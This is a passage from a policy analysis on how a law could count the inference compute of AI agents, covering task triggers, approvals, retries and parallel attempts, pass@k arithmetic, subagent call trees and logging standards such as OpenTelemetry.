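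Docker counts only the time its agents spend working because, it says, a two-minute limit could otherwise expire while the user was on a coffee break. But working time is still a poor measure of computing, because the amount done per minute varies. Anthropic's fast mode makes Opus 4.6 write output 2.5 times as quickly, and several subagents can work at once. A drafter who relies on time would do better to use it only to mark the period, and to count FLOP within it.

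### Work that no user message starts

A count that starts with a user's message would miss 35.8% of the tasks on Ant Group's platform. Zheng and colleagues call these tasks "agent-triggered", but the term covers any automated start, such as a schedule, so another agent wasn't necessarily involved.

The automated tasks were lighter on average. Both kinds had a median of two model calls, but the top 1% of user-triggered tasks made at least 39 calls, compared with at least 16 for the top 1% of automated tasks. Automated tasks also had shorter inputs and outputs, and their median duration was 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1 seconds for user-triggered tasks. Sessions with only user-triggered tasks accounted for 61% of all model calls, so automated tasks accounted for at most 39%.

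Small scheduled tasks can still add up to a lot of compute. Half of the recurring automated tasks belonged to groups that typically ran every 5.5 minutes or more often. A job that runs every 5.5 minutes starts about 260 times a day. If each run makes two calls the size of the leap-year one, the job uses about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP a day, though no single run exceeds 4.4 × 10^14. A goal rule could treat the whole series as one task, since its aim ("keep the libraries up to date") never ends, or treat each run as a task. Counting each run separately is more practical because every run has a recorded start and stop. A limit on the series would then have to apply to the total compute of its runs over a fixed period.

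When one agent starts another, the second agent has its own trigger, so a control rule applied literally would give it a separate count. The simplest safeguard is to add the second agent's calls to the count of the trigger that started the first. The same problem arises when the second agent returns its result. In Claude Code, a turn can end while a subagent is still working in the background. Anthropic explains that when the subagent finishes, the harness delivers its result to the main agent as a new turn, without a prompt from the user. A control rule should therefore keep the count open until all the work that the original trigger started has stopped.

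An agent may do much of its reading and reasoning during planning, before the user approves anything. *HERA* (2026), a study of an agent that measures quantum devices, counts active time only once the operator grants autonomy. That suits a study of unsupervised operation, but a compute limit that started at approval would leave out the first three of the 14 calls on the leap-year fault, and a company could move more work into planning, where it would not count. The count should start with the first call after the developer's request. If the developer rejects the plan, the planning calls still belong to the task.

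### Questions, approvals and corrections

An agent that stops to wait for an answer hasn't necessarily finished its task, and some software already records the difference. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference for developers whose programs exchange tasks with agents, classifies failed, rejected and cancelled tasks as terminal, and tasks waiting for the user's input or a login as interrupted. Messages can also carry separate identifiers for the task and the context, so a drafter wouldn't have to infer one from the other.

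Clarifying questions fit this distinction well and are a common reason for stopping. When Anthropic used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Zheng and colleagues treat a question and the work after the answer as parts of the same task. The median wait for an answer was 47 seconds, but 1% of waits lasted more than 25 minutes.

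Approval prompts are harder for the control rule because products handle them differently. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the prompt belongs to the turn in progress, which resumes after the user decides. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, a request for approval ends the turn. The nine-call leap-year job from earlier has eight tool requests. If each of them needed approval and each approval ended a unit, the job would be nine units of one call each. If the developer had switched on automatic approval, it would be one unit of nine calls. A legal limit shouldn't change ninefold with a setting that users can switch on themselves. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%.

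When a user types "continue", the agent gets a new trigger but keeps the same goal. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's developers, runs an example in which a research agent has a spending cap of $0.10. The agent stops at $0.12 because the system checks the cap only between model calls. When the developer raises the cap to $5, the agent resumes the same turn and finishes the report at a total of $1.83. If raising the cap had started a new count, the records would contain one job of $0.12 and another of $1.71.

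Products also differ on when they reset their counters. Docker's budget applies to a whole session rather than each message, but restarting the server resets it, even if the user resumes the same conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code restores an unfinished goal when the user reopens a session but resets its turn count, timer and token count to zero. These may be sensible choices for a product, but a legal limit would need a count that persists after a restart.

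One workable test for a message like "continue" is whether it would make sense to an agent that hadn't seen the earlier work. If it wouldn't, the old count continues. This test would sometimes combine two goals, since it would also treat "now do the same for time zones" as part of the leap-year task. That is probably the safer error for a compute limit, because the opposite error would give the agent a new allowance every time someone types a short reply.

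The same mid-task correction can produce different turn counts. A Codex user can add a message to the turn in progress, such as OpenAI's example, "Actually focus on failing tests first." If the user instead interrupts the agent and then types that sentence, Codex ends the first turn and starts a second. The goal stays the same either way, as it seems to in many interruptions. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 5% were to change the requirements.

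Keeping two counts handles all four cases. The main count runs from the trigger until the agent reports that it has finished, fails or is cancelled, and pauses only for questions, approvals and corrections. The second resets to zero at each human decision and should be used for unsupervised work. *HERA* uses a similar method. It counts every operator message after the grant of autonomy as an intervention, and it measures active time until the agent concludes, excluding only the time spent waiting.

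In the invented log, the main count would combine the control rule's first three units into one unit of 14 calls. This would give units of 14, 2 and 2 calls, the same as under the goal rule, without anyone having to interpret the goal. The main count and the goal rule would still differ when an agent reports success but the developer finds that the fault remains.

### Agents that never finish

Some agents never reach an end. Avilla gives the example of a coding agent that keeps retrying an unreliable test until morning. Developers usually add a second way to stop. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex, which also has a goal command, loops until it judges the goal complete or uses up a set token budget. Claude Code's harness returns control to the user if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, but the goal stays open. In Anthropic's toolkit for building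 agents, the final message includes a field that shows whether the task succeeded or hit a limit, so an auditor could separate finished jobs from those cut off.

A ceiling works even if the task never ends, because the agent passes it at a particular call. A duty to report large tasks after they finish would never apply to an endless task, so it should take effect as soon as the running total passes the threshold.

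A limit on inactivity can end the count for an abandoned task, which might otherwise include the user's next job. Five minutes would be too short, because about 7% of the answers to agents' questions on Ant Group's platform took longer than that. An hour would have covered more than 99% of them, although these figures leave out questions that nobody answered. But a one-hour limit would also let an operator who isn't in a hurry wait an hour and continue the same task with a fresh allowance.

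## Retries and parallel attempts

A system may do the same work several times within one count and use only one of the results. If the developer's harness runs the whole leap-year job five times and keeps the best fix, the model performs about 9.8 × 10^15 FLOP, compared with 2.0 × 10^15 for one run. A drafter can count every attempt, only the attempt whose result was used, or only the attempt that used the most compute.

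Attempts at the same job rarely have the same length. Suppose the five runs take 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 model calls, still 45 in total, and the developer keeps the fix from the eight-call run. The last two rows of the table show this case, and the other rows show smaller repetitions. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Every attempt | Attempt used | Largest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine calls times out twice, then succeeds | 2.4 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^15 |
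| The agent gives up on a fix after 12 calls and makes another in 8 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| The user rejects a 10-call run and presses "regenerate", and the next run takes 8 | 3.9 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| The provider's service makes five parallel attempts | 9.8 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| The customer makes five parallel attempts | 9.8 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^15 |

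Under the same ceiling of 2 × 10^15 FLOP, all five rows exceed the limit if every attempt counts, and none does if only the used attempt counts. If the limit applies to the largest attempt, every row except the network error exceeds it, but only because one run in each of those rows happened to need more than nine calls.

### Five ways to repeat work

Client software often resends a failed call without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Python SDK* retries twice by default after certain errors, including a timeout, which normally comes after ten minutes. The Python library described in Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* retries up to four times. The added computing depends on where the first call failed. If the provider refused it because the customer was sending too many calls, the model never ran. If the connection dropped near the end of a long answer, the model may have done almost all the work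 already and must start again.

Counting the FLOP the model performs handles both situations. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* describes a cruder rule, under which unsuccessful requests count toward a customer's per-minute limits. That rule discourages floods of retries, but it would overstate the compute used by refused calls. A drafter could also exempt retries that follow a provider's own fault, though this would probably change few totals. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on audit paperwork, outside errors ended fewer than 1% of runs.

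An agent's second try is harder to separate from its first. In the leap-year job, the first edit leaves a test failing, so the agent changes another line. That second edit builds on the first and on everything the agent had read by then, so nobody could say which calls belong to "the attempt used". Even an agent that throws away its changes and starts over has learned what doesn't work. When an agent retries, counting every call is the only rule an auditor could apply from the logs.

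The "regenerate" button needs its own rule. It resends the original request, which an agent can understand without having seen the previous work, so the test suggested earlier for messages like "continue" would start a new count. A definition should therefore state that a new attempt at the same request adds to the old total. The separate count for unsupervised work can still reset, because the user has presumably looked at the answer before rejecting it.

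Inside a provider's service, one request can start many attempts. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, describes a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes an older interface with a setting called "best_of", which generates up to 20 candidates on the company's servers and returns the one with the highest average log probability per token. All the candidates use up the customer's token quota, but the customer has sent one input and received one output, which most people would recognise as a single model call. Anyone writing a per-call limit would have to state that it covers the candidates the customer never receives.

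A customer can get much the same effect by sending five requests and comparing the answers. The compute used and the likely gain in quality are similar, so there is no good reason for a law to treat the two arrangements differently. In practice, though, the provider receives five requests that may have nothing linking them.

### What a limit on single attempts misses

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

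1 − (1 − p)^k

For a task on which the model succeeds 5% of the time, and with attempts the size of the leap-year job, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| 50 | 92% | 9.8 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.0 × 10^17 |

A system that runs a model a hundred times on a task will almost always get at least one success, even if the model fails 19 times out of 20, and no single attempt is larger than an ordinary bug fix. Researchers have called the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds "pass@k" since the paper on OpenAI's original Codex model introduced the measure, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026).

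In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared two sizes of the same coding model. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version eight times on each problem, checked the programs against visible tests and picked one that passed, if any did. On hidden tests, the result matched a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version on one benchmark and beat it on three others, by 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points.

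If all attempts have the same length, each of the small model's attempts takes about 22% of the FLOP of the large model's single attempt, and all eight together take 175%. A limit on single attempts would therefore make the small model appear to use much less compute. Elapsed time would give the same false impression, because the eight attempts finished sooner than the large model's one attempt on every benchmark. A graphics processor generating a single answer spends most of its time moving parameters from memory, so it can generate several at once in little extra time.

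A limit on single attempts could lead operators to use more compute. In *FinancialAuditBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of the time at medium reasoning effort, at an average cost of $2.96 per run. At maximum effort it passed 71% of the time, at $8.27 per run. Eight medium runs had a 76% chance of including at least one pass and cost almost $24 in total. A limit equivalent to $5 per attempt would rule out the typical maximum-effort run but allow all eight medium runs, which together cost nearly three times as much.

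Counting only the attempt whose result is used understates compute most in searches. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's model to look for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. A thousand runs cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, cost under $50, a figure that Carlini and colleagues write "only makes sense with full hindsight". A record of that run alone would leave out nearly all the computing behind the discovery. Carlini and colleagues asked each agent to focus on a different file, so the runs were not identical attempts, and other runs produced several dozen further findings.

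Tests before release have the same weakness if testers report only a success rate. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. An attacker may need only one exploit, so a low success rate per attempt does not show that the model is harmless. Testers should therefore state their budget as both the number of attempts allowed and the maximum size of each.

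### How independent the attempts are

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This seems to hold well for one model working repeatedly on one problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five sessions in which a small language model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. They estimate the correlation between attempts at a given problem at about 0.0007, where 1 would mean that all attempts in a session succeed or fail together.

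Agents' attempts may be less independent of one another than short mathematics answers are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a shared prompt template and the state of a cache as possible links between runs. It also proves that such shared conditions can only lower the chance of at least one success relative to the formula's result.

Putting an average success rate into the formula causes a bigger error. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of a set of tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 5%, but a hundred attempts at each task would solve about 50% of the tasks, not the 99.4% calculated from the average.

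In recent results, repeated runs helped less than the formula predicts. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 44% in a single run to 76% for at least one pass in eight runs, where the formula predicts 99%. Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 69% to 87%, where the formula predicts more than 99.9%. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, and one model passed eight of the tasks on every attempt and failed five on every attempt. More attempts don't necessarily solve the hardest tasks. Galanti and colleagues found that 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of the problems in one benchmark.

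Switching models may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of requests, in which later work builds on earlier work. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated. For 44 of the chains, no model succeeded on its first attempt. After each model had made eight attempts, 19 of those chains were still unfinished.

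A regulator should not discount repeated attempts at a single task. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction in which k attempts are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between attempts. Bay and Yearick measured a correlation of about 0.40 across all 500 mathematics problems together, which would reduce 100 attempts to 2.5, but almost all of that correlation comes from some problems being harder than others. For a fixed problem, the correlation is 0.0007, and 100 attempts are worth about 94. Bay and Yearick apply this correction to estimates of average accuracy, and find no comparable ceiling on the chance that repeated attempts at a solvable problem include a correct one.

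### Recognising a success

Multiple attempts are useful only if someone can identify a correct answer among them. In the same mathematics data, at least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The 45% figure had levelled off by about 64 attempts. Where the most common answer is wrong, further attempts make a vote more likely to choose that wrong answer.

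Software that judges finished work chooses better than chance but still makes many mistakes. *FunDM* (2026) had a model choose among about eight coding-agent runs on each of 100 tasks, and every task had both passing and failing runs. Picking at random would have solved 55 tasks on average, the model's choices solved 74, and a perfect judge would have solved all 100. Existing tests help a great deal. With 50 attempts on one of the benchmarks that Galanti and colleagues used, the small model reached 67.9% when visible tests guided the choice and 53.5% when it had to write its own tests.

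The second assumption often holds in cybersecurity. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, so an agent could confirm a crash without a person's judgement. All 112 bugs they had earlier found this way and sent to Firefox were real. Someone who asks a model how to make a dangerous chemical has no equally quick check, and may need a laboratory to tell a good answer from a bad one. A hundred attempts are therefore probably worth far more to someone attacking software than to someone making a weapon.

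A statute could hardly set a different rule for every kind of checker, so counting all attempts is the safer default for a limit on small models with heavy inference. The count should also include the calls that compare the attempts. Those calls can use substantial compute, because a judge model may have to read long records of each run before it picks one.

A limit on the largest attempt has the narrower use of restricting how long an agent works before anyone checks on it. With five parallel runs of nine calls each, the longest unsupervised stretch is nine calls. The size of the largest attempt doesn't reflect the agents' combined work, which is 45 calls.

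### Luck and the size of a run

Even without deliberate retries, two runs of the same task can use very different amounts of compute. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. Total tokens on the same task differed by up to 30 times, though a model's most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

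Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The more expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably tell when a problem is beyond them.

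Most of these tokens were cached, so the spread in FLOP could be narrower or wider than the spread in tokens. A follow-up, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), measured cost instead, which at least gives cached tokens less weight. It ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five problems of the same kind. The cost of repeats with identical instructions and settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Cutting the instructions to a bare description raised the average cost by 29.7%, but no change of wording reduced the variation between repeats.

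Chance therefore partly decides which runs cross a limit, even when the model, instructions and purpose are the same. Suppose the leap-year job's compute varies by Smékal's factor around a median of 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. A limit at the median would stop half of all runs, one at 1.5 times the median would stop about 8%, and one at twice the median about 1%.

If a limit applies to the largest attempt, luck matters more as attempts are added. When each run has an 8% chance of exceeding a ceiling of 1.5 times the median, the chance that at least one of five runs exceeds it is 1 − 0.92^5, or about 35%. The total over five runs would vary by only about 13%, compared with 30% for a single run, because long runs partly offset short ones. Counting every attempt is therefore less arbitrary, as well as harder to avoid, provided the ceiling allows for the number of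 attempts a normal task needs.

Compute use varies in ways operators can't easily predict. When Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Smékal did better by running the new task once at a cheap setting and combining the result with costs from four other tasks, but the typical error was still 36%. If operators had to declare a task's compute in advance, their figures would be inaccurate, so a limit has to be based on the compute counted as the task runs.

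### Harmless work that goes wrong

Counting failed attempts toward a compute limit can seem unfair to someone whose agent was unlucky. A developer with an unreliable test might use five times as much compute as a colleague who fixed the same fault on the first try, without posing any greater risk. Heavy use is also common in ordinary work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. Among weeks in which engineers saved a similar number of code changes, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th.

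The European Commission's training guidelines offer some support to both sides, since they count rejected samples but exempt some failed experiments. By analogy, the four unused fixes in the leap-year job should count because they were part of choosing the fifth. There is a stronger case for exempting a job that the developer abandons without any result, at least under a limit meant to measure capability.

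Nobody knows during a run whether it will end in failure, and afterwards the operator has a reason to say that it did. Someone searching for software flaws could run an agent a thousand times and report 999 failures. Those failures are part of how the search works, but they would look like bad luck if each run were treated separately.

A better answer to the unfairness is to attach only mild consequences to crossing a limit. If the agent has to pause and ask whether to continue, the unlucky developer loses a minute and may learn that the agent has been rereading the same file. Accuracy levels off in runs that use more compute, so the pause would often come at a useful time. A hard ceiling is harder to defend because it could stop a harmless job one call before the tests pass.

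## Subagents and teams of agents

An agent can split a job into parts and start another agent for each part. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for laboratories, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist subagents and a reviewer agent that checks their citations and calculations, according to R&D World. A limit that covered only the coordinating agent's calls would leave out much of the computing.

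### How a call tree forms

Suppose the developer from the leap-year example asks for the same fault to be fixed in ten programs. The agent that receives the request becomes the lead agent, and the work goes as follows:

1. The developer's message triggers the lead agent's first model call.
2. The model outputs a tool request to start a subagent, with written instructions such as "fix leap-year errors in the billing program".
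3. The harness opens a separate history for the subagent and puts the instructions in it.
4. The subagent runs its own loop of model calls and tools until it has an answer.
5. The harness adds the answer to the lead agent's history, and the lead agent's next call processes it as new input.

The lead agent can start the ten subagents one after another or all at once. If the harness allows it, a subagent can start subagents of its own. A call tree is a diagram that links each call to the calls it led to, with the developer's message as the root. The lead agent processes only the subagents' answers, not the files they read, so its log shows little of the total compute.

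The compute of the whole tree is a sum over every call in it:

C(root) = Σ 2 × Nᵢ × tᵢ

This applies the earlier rule of thumb to each call i, with Nᵢ active parameters and tᵢ fresh tokens. An agent can get the same total by adding the compute of its own calls to the totals its subagents report.

If the lead agent and the ten subagents each make nine calls of the usual size, the tree has 99 calls and uses about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Model size must be recorded separately for each call because operators mix models. For example, Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams vs Subagents* recommends a cheaper model for the workers than for the lead. If the ten subagents ran on the much smaller gpt-oss-120b, the same number of tokens would take about 3.0 × 10^15 FLOP.

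### Three ways to charge for a tree

A per-agent rule counts each agent's compute separately. A root rule counts all of the compute toward the trigger at the top. A foresight rule counts work toward that trigger only if the trigger's operator could have foreseen or controlled it. The table compares the three rules for the ten-program job and for a version in which one subagent unexpectedly starts 20 more agents of the same size.

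| Rule | Ten subagents | Ten subagents, plus 20 unexpected ones |
|---|---|---|
| Per agent | 11 counts of 2.0 × 10^15 | 31 counts of 2.0 × 10^15 |
| Root | One count of 2.2 × 10^16 | One count of 6.1 × 10^16 |
| Foresight | One count of 2.2 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^16 for the root; 3.9 × 10^16 charged elsewhere or to nobody |

A per-agent ceiling of 2 × 10^15 FLOP would stop none of these agents. An operator could get around it by adding agents, just as with parallel runs. Separate counts still help show which agent used most of the budget, but they don't limit the job's total compute.

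The root rule closes that gap, but it counts 20 agents that nobody requested against a developer who typed one sentence. Like the goal rule, it lets a developer get a separate count for each program by sending ten messages instead of one.

The foresight rule is hard to apply while the agents are running, though it looks fairer. Someone has to decide what the operator could have expected, probably long after the agents have finished, whereas enforcing a ceiling requires a number before the next call. The rule also rewards operators for not finding out how their subagents behave. Usually there is little to decide, since one harness starts all the agents and can refuse to start more.

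It's probably best to use the root rule to count compute and the foresight rule to assign blame. The whole tree of agents would have to pause when its total compute reached the limit, whoever was responsible, but a penalty would apply only if the operator could have prevented the excess.

### How much teams of agents use

Claude Code offers both subagents and agent teams. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents report to the main agent, while teammates share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly. Anthropic warns that teams use "significantly more tokens" than a single session and recommends a single session or subagents for work with many dependencies.

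Developers' figures for the difference are rough. The figure in MindStudio's *Why Claude Code Sub-Agents Cost 7x More Tokens* comes from Anthropic's documentation, where it applies to agent teams whose members run in plan mode (working out a plan before they change anything), not to subagents in general. Morph estimates that a team of three uses three to four times as many tokens as one session doing the same work in sequence, so each teammate uses, on average, at least as many tokens as a single agent would for the whole job. Neither figure separates cached tokens from fresh ones, so the ratio in FLOP could be quite different.

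Many teams of agents doing harmless work would therefore exceed a ceiling based on an ordinary single-agent job. But if each session had its own allowance, very large projects would look ordinary. Morph reports that Anthropic built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, with 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000, an average of $10 per session.

A larger search took place in biology. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found a previously uncharacterised enzyme system with only high-level direction from its scientists. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how they deployed instances of Claude Code to search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes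 that copy RNA into DNA.

*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes an enzyme search that began with one prompt. About 950 agents then worked in parallel for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 priorities. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an odd enzyme.

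The average is about 221,000 tokens per agent. If all of them were fresh and the model had 100 billion active parameters, the search would come to:

- One agent: 2 × 10^11 × 221,000 ≈ 4.4 × 10^16 FLOP
- All 950 agents: 2 × 10^11 × 2.1 × 10^8 ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

The total is about 23 times what the average developer in the coding records would use in eight months at the example's rate. Under a ceiling of 10^17 FLOP per agent, the average agent in the search would have used less than half its allowance. The same ceiling applied to the root prompt would have stopped the search after about 0.24% of the work.

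The assumption about fresh tokens is uncertain, but 221,000 tokens per agent is too few to include much cached input. A single call in the leap-year job has about 120,000 tokens, including cached ones, so 221,000 would cover fewer than two calls of that size. If the 210 million tokens cover only the text the agents wrote, the true FLOP total is higher.

The 21-hour duration is an even worse measure of the computing. Each agent averaged about three tokens per second over that time, far below a model's normal generation speed, so either most of the agents ran for only part of the period or they spent much of it waiting for their tools.

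### Why simultaneous calls are a poor sign of teamwork

The Ant Group records suggest that a provider that sees only a stream of incoming calls could rarely identify a team of agents by looking for calls that run at the same time. Zheng and colleagues call a task branching if one of its model calls has more than one successor, meaning that the work splits into separate continuations. Only 1.63% of tasks branch, but those tasks contain 7.04% of the calls and 11.21% of the execution time. The median model time is 157 seconds for branching tasks, compared with 17.6 seconds for tasks whose calls form a single chain.

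Zheng and colleagues then examined pairs of sibling calls, which follow the same earlier call but continue with different contexts. Only 0.225% of the pairs overlapped in time, and in 84% the second call started more than ten seconds after the first. Even when the two calls started within two seconds of each other, only 1.351% of pairs overlapped, because the first call had usually finished before the second began. A rule that detected branching only from simultaneous calls would miss nearly all of these cases.

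These figures describe branches inside a task, which aren't necessarily subagents. Zheng and colleagues record a subagent's launch as a link between two tasks. Counting branches both within and between tasks raises the share to about 6.8% of tasks, though that includes cases where two ordinary tasks continue from the same earlier one. The overlap figures may not apply to a harness that starts many subagents at once, as in the enzyme search.

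If the platform records a subagent's work as a separate task, a limit on each recorded task becomes a limit on each agent, whatever the drafter intended. To find the total, an auditor would have to follow the links between the tasks and add up their compute.

### Passing an identifier from call to call

Labeling the work is more reliable. When a trigger arrives, the harness creates a root identifier and passes it to every subagent with the instructions. Each model call logs the identifier next to its token count, so adding up the counts for one identifier gives the total for the tree. The log should also name each call's parent, which the root rule doesn't need but a foresight rule does, because someone has to find out which agent started the unexpected calls.

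OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides much of the record-keeping this requires. It stores each operation as a "span", which can point to a parent span, so that the records of one piece of work form a tree. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover single model calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add a span for invoking an agent, with fields for the agent's identifier, the conversation, the model's name and the number of input, output and cached tokens. To convert the token counts into FLOP, an auditor would still need the number of active parameters from the provider.

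However, the identifiers are easy to lose. The agent conventions still have "Development" status. They call for an agent identifier only if one applies and a conversation identifier only when one is available, and they recommend token counts but don't require them. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, considers the fields for ordinary chat mature enough for production but says those for agents and multi-agent systems are still evolving.

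The chain can break when a harness manages its own conversation history. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, recording software should fill in the conversation identifier when it is readily available, such as when a framework stores the history. Developers who keep the history themselves "MAY" add it, so it may be missing. Even when present, the identifier can mark the wrong unit, because it refers to a conversation or session, which may cover several tasks.

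Drupal, a system for running websites, linked the calls of parent agents and subagents with improvised tags, which Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* calls "an undocumented convention with no owner". Every program that displayed the records had to work out the grouping for itself, and no existing program could read a newly introduced tag. The page proposes copying the tag into OpenTelemetry's standard conversation field.

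Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of their records to save storage, and the agent conventions list the fields that matter for choosing the sample. A sample can reveal a slow component, but it can't be used to enforce a ceiling because the missing spans might contain most of a tree. Caparelli Piochi notes a similar problem with agents' reasoning records, which are spread across calls, instances and tool outputs, with nobody systematically keeping them.

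Bills are more complete, but they group usage by organisation or member. According to Anthropic's documentation, organisations that use Claude Code through its developer platform or a cloud provider pay per token, while usage on team and enterprise plans comes out of each member's allowance. Such a bill would include the subagents' tokens but would not show which request led to them.

Adding up the log afterwards is not enough to enforce a ceiling. Even a shared running counter that each agent checks before making a call can let the total exceed the ceiling. If the tree has room for one more call and ten subagents check the counter at the same moment, all ten will go ahead, and the total will be nine calls too high, or about 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP.

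Alternatively, the lead agent can divide its allowance. With a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP, it could keep 5 × 10^15 and give each of the ten subagents 2 × 10^15. A subagent that started subagents of its own would have to share its part with them, so the whole tree of agents couldn't exceed the ceiling however deep it grew.

The drawback is that some subagents get more compute than they need and others get too little. If the subagents' compute varied as much as Smékal found in repeated runs, nearly half would run out before finishing, even though the tree as a whole would probably have stayed under its ceiling. The harness can reduce the problem by passing what the shorter runs didn't use to the longer ones.

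### Structures that don't form a neat tree

Sometimes two lead agents use the same subagent. If it handles their requests one at a time, each model call still has one parent, so the ordinary sum works. Compute is harder to assign when the same work serves both, such as a single summary of a shared code library. If the summary takes nine calls and each lead agent makes nine of its own, counting the summary in full for both gives each a total of 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP, while splitting it equally gives each 2.9 × 10^15.

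For a ceiling, counting the shared calls in full toward both lead agents is safer than splitting them. With a split, a subagent with a thousand parents would add almost nothing to any one parent's count, even though each received the full benefit. But regulators shouldn't add these full counts together to estimate total consumption. Here they add up to 7.8 × 10^15 FLOP, but the models performed only 5.9 × 10^15. If both lead agents belong to the same tree, the root's sum should include the shared calls only once.

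Compute is harder to count when agents belong to different companies, because the company that sends a request usually can't see how the other carries it out. The sender's record may show a single invocation even if the other company's agent starts 20 more. A tool that runs a model internally poses the same problem. The receiving company could return a FLOP total with its answer, which would reveal less about its business than a full log. OpenTelemetry's span for invoking an agent can describe a remote service and already has token fields, so a compute total would be a small addition.

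If no total comes back, the foresight rule is a reasonable fallback. Each company would be responsible for the agents it runs and would start a new count with each incoming request. A statute should then treat affiliated companies as one, because otherwise an operator could get a new allowance by sending subagents' work through a subsidiary.

A team of agents that work as equals may still have been started by a single session. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* explains that in a Claude Code team, one session creates the team and starts the teammates, which then pick their own tasks and talk among themselves. If every agent carries the identifier of the request that created the team, the total compute is the same no matter who put a task on the shared list or who claimed it.

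That approach works less well for *The Station* (2025), a simulated scientific community in which agents read each other's papers, submit experiments and publish results without central coordination. Whoever launched the simulation could serve as the root, but then months of unrelated research might count as one task. If several people had contributed agents, there wouldn't be a single launch to count from. A better unit in both cases is each principal's total compute over a rolling window, such as the last 24 hours.

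Separate Claude Code sessions can also exchange messages without forming a team. One could treat a message that sets an idle agent to work as a trigger, and add that agent's calls to the sender's tree. A message to an agent that is already busy would leave the two counts separate. An operator could evade this rule by keeping agents busy with trivial work so that they never counted as idle.

Finally, a subagent can keep running after its parent finishes. This may be common on Ant Group's platform, where the median gap between a call that used the subagent tool and the next call was 1.39 seconds, while the median task with a single model call took 4.0 seconds. Many lead agents therefore probably continued before their subagents had finished. The longest 1% of gaps lasted more than 14 minutes.

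Suppose the lead agent in the ten-program job finishes its nine calls when six subagents are done and the other four have made three calls each. The total is then 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about three quarters of the final 2.2 × 10^16. If the log closes when the lead agent's session ends, the remaining 24 calls won't be counted toward any task. The count should stay open for them, as with Claude Code's background subagents, even if the user has cancelled the lead agent. If one of the subagents later accepts a job from someone else, that request is a new trigger and starts a new count.

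## Tool calls and computing outside the model

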